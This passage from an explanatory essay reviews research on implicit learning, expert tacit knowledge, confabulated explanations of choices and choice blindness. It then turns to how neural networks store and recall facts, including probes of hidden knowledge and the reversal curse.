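Defenders of implicit learning reply that recognition and prediction tests may pick up unconscious knowledge too. A participant might find a pair of letters familiar without knowing why, or feel their fingers drawn to the right key. Shanks and St. John doubt this, partly because people practise pressing the key for the current position, whereas the prediction test requires them to press the key for the next one. But they concede that they may be wrong to assume that only conscious knowledge affects the test.

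The two camps have therefore often measured different things. Perruchet and colleagues (1992), in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, observed that researchers who found inaccessible knowledge typically asked for free descriptions, while those who disagreed used tests closer to recognition. Paul Reber of Northwestern University (2013) notes that defining implicit learning by a lack of awareness requires a precise definition of consciousness. This definition of implicit learning also causes trouble because people often form conscious and unconscious memories of the same experience at once.

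Whether people learn rules or fragments also remains open. According to *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* (2018), credible results support both views, and grammars like Reber's are poorly suited to deciding between them because permitted chunks capture most of their structure.

Evidence against unconscious learning also comes from a related task, contextual cueing, in which people search for a target among other shapes and become faster when a layout repeats. Researchers who then test whether participants recognise the repeated layouts usually report that they don't. A 2016 meta-analysis by Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks pooled 181 analyses of such tests from 73 studies and found recognition clearly above chance, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Individual studies had often missed this effect because they tested too few people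 with too few questions. The pooled result undermines the claim that participants were unaware, although it doesn't show that the layouts they recognised were the ones they searched faster.

Tests of performance can also fail to detect learning. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (2024) describes three experiments that found no evidence of artificial grammar learning in people's reaction times. A researcher who compares a weak test of learning with a weak test of awareness can get almost any pattern of results by chance.

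Much of this dispute, though, does not affect the question of what people can report. Shanks and St. John do not dispute that people perform better than they can explain, only that this shows unconscious learning. Someone who recognises the pair TX has said little about the grammar, and the experimenter had to work out what people might have learned before asking about it. If Shanks and St. John are right, much tacit knowledge is reportable, but only to someone who already has a good idea of what to ask.

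Some people do become able to describe a sequence as they practise. Esser and Haider (2017), in *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task*, contrast two explanations. The knowledge might grow stronger until it becomes conscious, or people might notice a change in their own performance, such as an unexpectedly fast response, and look for the reason. In the second case, they would be learning about themselves by studying what they do, much as the chess program would have to.

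### What chick sexers know

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, but the two look almost identical. Professional sexers open the chick's vent, glance at a bump the size of a pinhead and decide. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they do it.

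Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out how chick sexers tell males from females. Irving Biederman, an expert on how people recognise shapes, had puzzled over published pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without seeing the difference. He and Margaret Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and had him circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. When they looked only at these areas, they noticed that the genital bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

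To test the rule, they asked 36 students and academics with no experience to sex the same 18 pictures, nine of males and nine of females. Half of them then read an instruction sheet for about a minute. It told them where to find the bump and that a male's looks round, like a ball or watermelon, whereas a female's looks pointed or flat. The instructed group's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while those who tried again without instruction got slightly worse. Five professional sexers with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72%.

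The instructed novices outscored the professionals on the pictures, but they hadn't become better chick sexers. The pictures showed many rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle live chicks, whose bump they can press to make its shape clearer. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type was, the gap narrowed, with instructed novices scoring about 90% and professionals about 84%. The professionals estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy on live birds, and several years to learn all the rare types.

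The pattern of mistakes suggests that experts rely on the same feature that novices were taught to use. Before instruction, the correlation between how hard novices and professionals found each picture was only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82. However, some photographs made a concave bump look convex, which would mislead anyone who looked at the right place. The experts also said they compared chicks with a large number of remembered "types", and one put the number at 45 for each sex. A simple rule about shape may therefore account for most of what they know, with the rest made up of remembered exceptions that can't be described briefly.

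Carlson could convey part of what he knew. He could show the researchers where to look and recognise a correct description when he saw one, and some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy". But it took a specialist in shapes to turn the skill into a sheet of instructions. None of the professionals remembered seeing such simple diagrams during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check the results.

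### What experts leave out

Surgeons, who are used to explaining what they do, also leave out a lot. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled by interviewing the same three surgeons and three others. On average, the experts left out 71% of the steps that involved clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

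The interviews used cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and repeatedly asks what they do, how they choose between options and what signs they rely on. The surgeons described 44% of the steps before this questioning and 66% with it.

So some of the missing knowledge was easy to recover with the right questions. The surgeons may have thought some steps too obvious to mention, which would be a failure of teaching rather than an inability to report. But the study may also underestimate how much experts can't say, because its list of steps came from interviews. A step that none of the six surgeons could put into words wouldn't be on the list. Even under questioning, each surgeon missed about a third of the list on average, so it took several of them to compile it.

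### Can describing a memory damage it?

Trying to put something into words can make it harder to recognize. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber's face, while others named US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called this effect "verbal overshadowing".

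A large replication in 2014, in which laboratories in several countries followed the same plan, confirmed the effect but found that its size depends on timing. When people described the robber immediately after the video and saw the line-up about 20 minutes later, the description reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes before describing him and then saw the line-up, the reduction was 16 points.

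One explanation is that people start relying on their description, which leaves out most of what they saw. This would fit Polanyi's point that we recognise a face without being able to say how. Another is that struggling to describe a face makes people more cautious, and so more inclined to say the robber isn't there. Researchers can't use the replication to distinguish between these explanations because the robber was in every line-up. If some line-ups had left him out, they could have checked whether people who had described him also made fewer false identifications, as they would if they were more cautious.

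## How accurate are people's explanations of their own choices?

People readily give reasons for buying a coat or disliking a colleague, though they often struggle to state a rule they have learned. Polanyi had said that people know more than they can tell. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people also sometimes tell more than they can know, because many of the reasons they give are guesses.

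### Stockings and other everyday choices

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected them, almost everyone said no.

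The researchers found this effect by accident while trying, and failing, to influence people with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure what caused it, but suggested that shoppers look from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen the later items. If so, the choice depended on which pair a shopper examined last, and the researchers were not quite asking about the cause when they asked about position.

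In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight cues like this, the word pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. They could still recall nearly all the word pairs but didn't recognise them as a cause. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

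People also cited causes that had made no difference. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often people are wrong in daily life. They admitted that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it. They also said that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish.

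### The same theories an observer would use

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by remembering how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. People get their ideas about causes largely from a shared culture, so an observer should give much the same explanation. Both explanations should be right only when the real cause is a plausible one.

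Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. They varied five details, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each judgment. Observers who had not seen the file predicted how such details would affect their own judgments. The researchers calculated the true effect of each detail by comparing the average judgments of readers who had received it with those of readers who hadn't.

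The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the observers' predictions and the true effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers predicted it equally well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other judgments, the readers and observers agreed with each other but were wrong.

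Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This is a useful test for privileged access, but it can miss self-knowledge. For example, a person might remember what shaped her judgment of someone's intelligence while an observer guesses the same answer.

The data were also weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail, and each average is taken over many people. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, the average would hide how well each reader knew their own reasons. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised the statistical tests in several of these studies. When they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that the readers had access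 to what had influenced them. They recommended studying when people have such access instead of arguing over whether they have it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stocking experiment on different grounds, arguing that people who cite it against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could know that she chose the last pair because its knit looked finest without knowing why it looked that way.

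### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson usually compared groups, so they could rarely prove that a particular person's explanation was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) said that no experimental programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and presented the method as a way to do so.

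The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, they handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified in an interview afterwards were included. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Of the participants who hadn't noticed any swaps, 84% said they would have noticed such a trick. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

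Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations must have been invented, as when someone said they had chosen a woman for her dark hair, although the woman they originally chose was blonde. Others described the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many could have applied to either face.

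Johansson and colleagues considered the possibility that people also make up most of their reasons for real choices. The similarity between explanations of real and swapped choices doesn't establish this, because an invented reason can sound just like a true one. People may remember why they chose a face in an ordinary trial, whereas in a swapped trial they have to give a reason even though their memory conflicts with the picture in their hand.

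The same team found similar effects when they ran the test on a computer. Participants detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns and 32–37% of swaps between faces. In 2010 the team extended the method to the taste of jam and the smell of tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

People who don't notice that their answer has been changed may still remember what they originally thought. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach asked 88 people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how sympathetic 20 faces looked. They later altered three of each person's ratings by three points and asked the person to justify them. Participants missed the change on nearly 41% of these trials. But when the researchers told participants about the changes and asked for their original ratings, participants gave the altered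 rating only 3% of the time.

Some people also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, with swaps in eight of the 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants correctly identified 84%. They might have worked out some of these only after hearing about the trick, but 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers explained it. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps, whether or not they reported them.

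Ten participants never mentioned the wrong pictures during the task. Nine of them said they had thought these were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. Those reasons were not confabulations, because people who confabulate believe what they are saying.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the original experiment. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, compared with 83% for the colour photographs. This suggests that people do miss many swaps between faces. But they also failed to identify almost half the swaps they had reported at the time, so the later test must not have detected every swap they noticed. The 13% in the original experiment is therefore best read as the share of swaps people reacted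 to, which may be smaller than the share they noticed.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, an experimenter can briefly show a picture on one side of a screen so that only the opposite half of the brain receives it. In most people, only the left half controls speech.

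In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken claw to the left half of a teenage patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient, known as P.S., then chose matching pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had received no information about the snow, but he gave this explanation instead of saying he didn't know why he had picked the shovel.

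Gazzaniga saw similar behaviour when he flashed instructions to the right half of a patient's brain. A patient who got up in response to the word "walk" might say he was going to get a drink. Gazzaniga proposed that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does.

These cases are persuasive because the experimenters knew the true cause and knew that the half of the brain that produced the explanation had no access to it. One such case is enough to show that a person can give a false reason fluently and without sensing that anything is missing. But a few cases can't show how often other people do this. The patients had long histories of epilepsy, which can change how the brain organises language, and P.S. understood an unusual amount of language with the right half of his brain. In someone with an intact corpus callosum, information about the snow could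 have reached the areas that control speech.

In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) draws on a wider range of research to argue that people interpret themselves with the same brain mechanisms they use to understand others. They might still have better information about themselves than about others.

### When spoken reports are reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended spoken reports by specifying when to trust them. They proposed that people can report what is in their short-term memory, which holds whatever they are attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle only has to voice these thoughts, perhaps after putting images into words, and this does little to change the thinking. Someone asked for reasons, or for details they would normally ignore, may have to work out an answer instead.

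Pressing people to explain their choices can make their answers less accurate. In a study from the 1960s, a boy learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he accurately said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that was wrong.

When people say what they are doing as they do it, their words can match their actions very closely. In an experiment by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, participants stated a rule for sorting each card before placing it. They put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Stating a rule may itself have encouraged them to follow it, so the result doesn't prove that people who keep silent use the same rules.

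Ericsson and Simon argued that Nisbett and Wilson had often asked participants for information that had never been in their memories. A student who read the passage about the messy crib could not remember how the story would have felt without that passage. People also could not remember why they had behaved differently from another group, because they had never made that comparison. Other questions gave participants enough background to produce a plausible answer without searching their memories.

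They also blamed the delay between the choice and the question. That is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson usually asked immediately, often within seconds.

The two sides agreed about some of what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning to do, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that, under their own theory, people can report just this kind of information.

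Thinking aloud still leaves things out. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people learned to link pairs of words through a third word from an earlier list. Most could report using that word, but fewer did so after ten extra rounds of practice, presumably because they no longer needed to think of it. Thinking aloud may therefore reveal least about well-practised skills, such as expert chick sexing.

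Unless someone measures what people attend to, the theory also lets a defender of spoken reports explain away any false report by saying that the person never attended to the cause. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that nobody had measured this for Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

### How well do people know what matters to them?

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested each person's self-knowledge individually. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical rental homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had counted in their choices.

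The researchers also estimated this from the choices themselves. In the standard model, a person gives each feature a decision weight, which is a number for how much it matters (and has nothing to do with the weights in a neural network). The value of a home is then

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *w* is a decision weight and each *x* is the home's score on that feature, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A medium-sized home that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth 0.575 to them. The largest home with the worst kitchen is worth 0.75, so they should choose that one. A computer can work backwards from 100 choices to find the decision weights that best explain them.

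Many people use shortcuts instead. They may go by one decisive feature, treat every feature they care about as equally important, or consider only which home is better on each feature, not by how much. The researchers also fitted models of these shortcuts and their combinations. The full calculation best described only 40% of participants, although earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it.

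The decision weights that people reported matched those the researchers inferred from their choices with an average correlation of 0.80. A repeat of the study with a new set of choices for each person gave an average correlation of 0.86. When people chose between real films and had to watch one of the trailers, the correlation was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the first two correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

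People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurately inferring how that person had chosen. The observers' estimates had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' 0.80 and 0.57. The choosers were 24–35% more likely than the observers to identify the correct method.

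This is good evidence for privileged access, but it doesn't prove that people observe their own decisions directly. A person might know from experience that she hates small homes, while an observer would have to infer it. However, people who said they had more experience with such choices were no more accurate, and nor were observers who resembled the chooser in age, race or other demographic traits.

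The correlation for homes surprised specialists. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. They were right about the shortcuts, predicting on average that 36% of people would report all of them correctly.

People's accuracy in explaining their own choices ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Measures of attention, reasoning ability and how insightful people considered themselves did not predict who would be accurate. Someone who feels that they understand their own choices may therefore be no better at explaining them than someone who doesn't.

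Farber (2026), a college thesis, found less accurate self-knowledge. In the study, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine features and ranked the features by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the feature that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from picking at random. But 27 choices provide much less information about what someone values, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed a large number. Naming the most important feature is also a hard test when several matter about equally.

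### Why were the shoppers wrong and the renters right?

The people choosing homes had several advantages over the stocking shoppers. A table listed the features they were supposed to consider, and the researchers then asked about those same features. The instructions also told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, although they didn't know they would have to report it. The stocking shoppers had to find the cause themselves, and few people would think of it.

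People can be aware of something without recognising it as a cause of their behaviour. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. They asked participants about this influence in every way they could think of, and participants persistently denied it. The participants knew that others were there, just as the students knew the words they had memorised, but seem to have missed the connection between that fact and their own behaviour. A person comparing two homes, however, may think "this one is bigger, so I'll take it", which already connects the cause to the choice.

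The accuracy of people's explanations also depends on how the question is asked. Ericsson and Simon point out that people who merely agree when asked whether they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing. They are more likely to be remembering if they can name the goals and those goals fit the way they solved the problem. Listing possible causes in the question can help people recall the right one, but it can also lead them to endorse a plausible wrong one, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did.

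People can usually explain a choice better when they are asked about it sooner. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people revealed more about their decision-making when they spoke during a decision than when they described it afterwards. But the people choosing homes gave accurate reports after 100 choices. They had considered the same features repeatedly, so they had less need to remember any particular decision.

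Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment combining their method with Nisbett and Wilson's. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh the features of a choice, in ways that are hard to guess. If people could report how the cues had changed their choices, they would have to know something about their own decisions that they could not infer from a plausible theory.

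## How does a neural network store knowledge, and can it always retrieve it?

The people who chose between rental homes reported accurately partly because the researchers asked about the same features that the choices had involved. How someone asks also affects what a neural network can report. We can see why in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Two facts in four weights

Suppose a network has to store the capitals of France and Italy, and represents each country and each city as a pair of numbers:

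- France is (0.6, 0.8) and Paris is (1, 1).
- Italy is (0.8, −0.6) and Rome is (1, −1).

The country is the key used to look up the answer, its capital. To store France's capital, we multiply each number in the answer by each number in the key, which gives four products. We then do the same for Italy and add the two sets together.

| Weight | From France and Paris | From Italy and Rome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
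| First row, first column | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| First row, second column | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second row, first column | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Second row, second column | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The network keeps only the totals. They form a matrix, or grid of numbers, with rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). To look up a capital, multiply the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the key and add the results. For France:

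1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

−0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1

The result is (1, 1), or Paris. The same steps with Italy's key give (1, −1), or Rome.

Neither fact has a weight of its own. If someone changed the 0.2 to 0, France would give (0.84, 1) and Italy (1.12, −1), so both answers would be slightly wrong. With the weights intact, the network retrieves both facts exactly, so spreading facts over shared weights doesn't by itself stop a system from reporting them.

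The same method fails when the question is reversed. Multiplying the matrix by Paris gives (1.6, 1.2), which is neither France's key nor a multiple of it, though it is fairly close only because of the numbers chosen here. The four weights do contain the right answer. Transposing the matrix (swapping its rows and columns) and then multiplying by Paris gives (1.2, 1.6), exactly twice France's key. Anyone with a copy of the weights could do this, but a network that only multiplies by the original matrix can't.

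A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is more complex than this illustration. It has many layers and often billions of weights, does more than multiply, and learns its keys through training instead of having a person set them. But it too can hold information that a particular question fails to bring out. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), researchers who search for better prompts treat recall as "an addressability problem", in which the prompt has to lead the model to the right knowledge.

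### More features than dimensions

The keys for France and Italy are at right angles, so looking up one country retrieves nothing stored for the other. In two dimensions, only two keys can be at right angles to each other. If the network also stores a fact that pairs Spain, (1, 0), with Madrid, (0, 1), the rows of the matrix become (1.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 1.4). Looking up France now gives (1, 1.6), which is Paris plus 0.6 times Madrid.

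A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Large networks seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition, and to accept some interference between features as a result. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each feature was rare, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap did little harm because the features seldom occurred together. A large model can fit far more features because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right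 angles.

Superposition differs from distributed representation. The matrix for France and Italy spreads both facts over all four weights without interference between them. Interference might cause some recall failures in language models, but the main experiments on recall have not measured it.

### Stored facts and learned procedures

The matrix stores two facts, but someone who looks up a capital also follows a procedure of multiplying and adding. No key returns a description of that procedure, because it is what happens to every key. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59 is similar in this respect. Its weights make the method run, but that doesn't mean they also hold a description of it. (Whether either kind of storage counts as tacit knowledge depends on Davies's requirement of a common cause.)

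A model may contain no description of its own methods, just as the chess program contained no description of its early queen moves. In that case, a better question could not bring one out. We therefore can't use results about forgotten facts to judge how well models can describe their own methods.

It isn't always clear whether a model has stored an answer or works it out. A model may have memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 but calculate larger products, and it may infer a fact it never stored from facts it did store. Experimenters testing whether a model has stored a fact have to rule out such inferences.

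### Can a network recognise an answer it never gives?

Gekhman and colleagues found 40% more knowledge in the activations of three small models than in their output probabilities. This figure depends on how one counts knowledge. For each question, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's outputs or from a probe of its activations.

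One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The table shows how Google's Gemma 2 9B did under three scoring methods.

| Score | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
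| Probability of calling the answer true when asked | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe reading the activations | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although it did produce "Volvo". Asking it whether a given answer was true revealed more of its knowledge than asking for the answer. This method had the best output-based score in every comparison, but the probe scored higher.

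A probe might learn facts during its own training instead of reading them from the model. To prevent this, the researchers kept every person, company and book in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, because the activations can't show which answers are right if the model doesn't contain that information.

Even so, this hidden knowledge is hard to turn into better answers. The models' single most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and having the probe choose from 1,000 sampled answers raised this only to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%, so the models often failed to generate a correct answer that the probe would have picked. The probe's lead over the best output-based score was also smaller in a larger model. In a less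 extensive test of Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many weights, the probe found 12.5% more knowledge than that score.

The size of such a gap depends heavily on the baseline the probe is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers across fifty questions. This average gave them a direction in activation space, and they scored new answers by how far the activations lay along it. On two tests of factual knowledge, this method chose the right answer up to 32 percentage points more often than picking the answer to whose text the model assigned the highest probability. But text probability is a weak measure of what a model can express, as the Volvo example shows.

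Models may also have no single internal signal of truth. Armstrong and colleagues found a different direction for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, than for factual questions. In two of the three models they compared, the two directions were nearly perpendicular. A direction learned from factual questions did not help detect misconceptions.

### Facts that the largest models can't recall

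Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts using only the models' answers, because outsiders can't train probes on models whose weights are private. They gave each model eight tries at each prompt and counted it as a success if more than half of the gradable answers were right. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it succeeds on either of the two prompts that include the original Wikipedia passage, and *knows* the fact if it succeeds on all four questions without the passage. The leading models encoded nearly all the facts, but they couldn't recall a quarter to a third of them when answering directly, and still couldn't recall 11–12% when allowed to think first.

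Making a model larger mainly helps it store more facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model failed to encode fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. As the models grew, recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

Obscure facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. The best models on this test seem to have stored most of the obscure facts they got wrong, although researchers had often assumed that models make such errors because they never stored the facts. But all of these facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. Models may well have failed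 to store facts that appear only in less prominent places.

Under this definition, encoding is a kind of recall, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it can produce the fact after reading about a hundred words of the original article. It counts as not knowing the fact if it fails at least one shorter question. A recall failure therefore means that one prompt works and another doesn't, just as the matrix returns Paris for France but not France for Paris. The passage might also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess from context.

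The effect of thinking is good evidence that the facts were stored. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded, but only 5–20% of those they had not. It also made the models designed for thinking more consistent, which wouldn't happen if they were just trying a wider range of guesses.

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a simple fact, such as where a band played its first gig, even though there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in *Thinking to Recall*. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it has to answer, and recalling related facts can prime it for the one it needs. Recalling related facts can also backfire, because a model that invents one along the way is more likely to get the final answer wrong.

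By default, language models don't recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B gained just over one percentage point in recall. Thinking also takes time and money, which matters if a model has to do it for every fact it states.

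### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. For example, a model trained on their invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* might be able to say what Barrington directed but not who directed the film.

Not every reversed sentence is a fair test. All whales are mammals, but a model would be wrong to conclude that all mammals are whales. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question has to use the correct inverse of the original relation, such as "directed by" for "is the director of".

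Models can use information much more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they have learned it in training, so the curse is mainly a problem of memory rather than logic. One explanation is that, in ordinary training, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that begins with Barrington trains it to predict the film from the name but not the name from the film.

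Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether models need practice at predicting the first name in a fact from the rest in order to reverse it. They trained models on many facts in both directions, to teach them that the relations were reversible, but left out the reverse of some. With ordinary training, the models gave almost no correct answers to the missing reversals. The researchers then hid parts of each sentence, sometimes including the first name, and trained the models to fill them in. On invented facts about celebrities, this raised accuracy to 45% for Gemma 3 4B and 86% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell to zero if the researchers never hid the first name.

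Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a probe could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model succeeded by storing the reverse as a second entry, like a separate matrix for looking up countries by their capitals, rather than by using a single two-way memory. However, the models were small, and the probe could have missed a more complicated connection. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the curse another way, by adding regularising examples to the training data without changing the type of model.

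The reversal curse is much weaker in today's leading models than in these experiments. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had encoded. Without thinking, it recalled 82.9% of them when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking narrowed this gap from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, models did no worse in the reverse direction, and most did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

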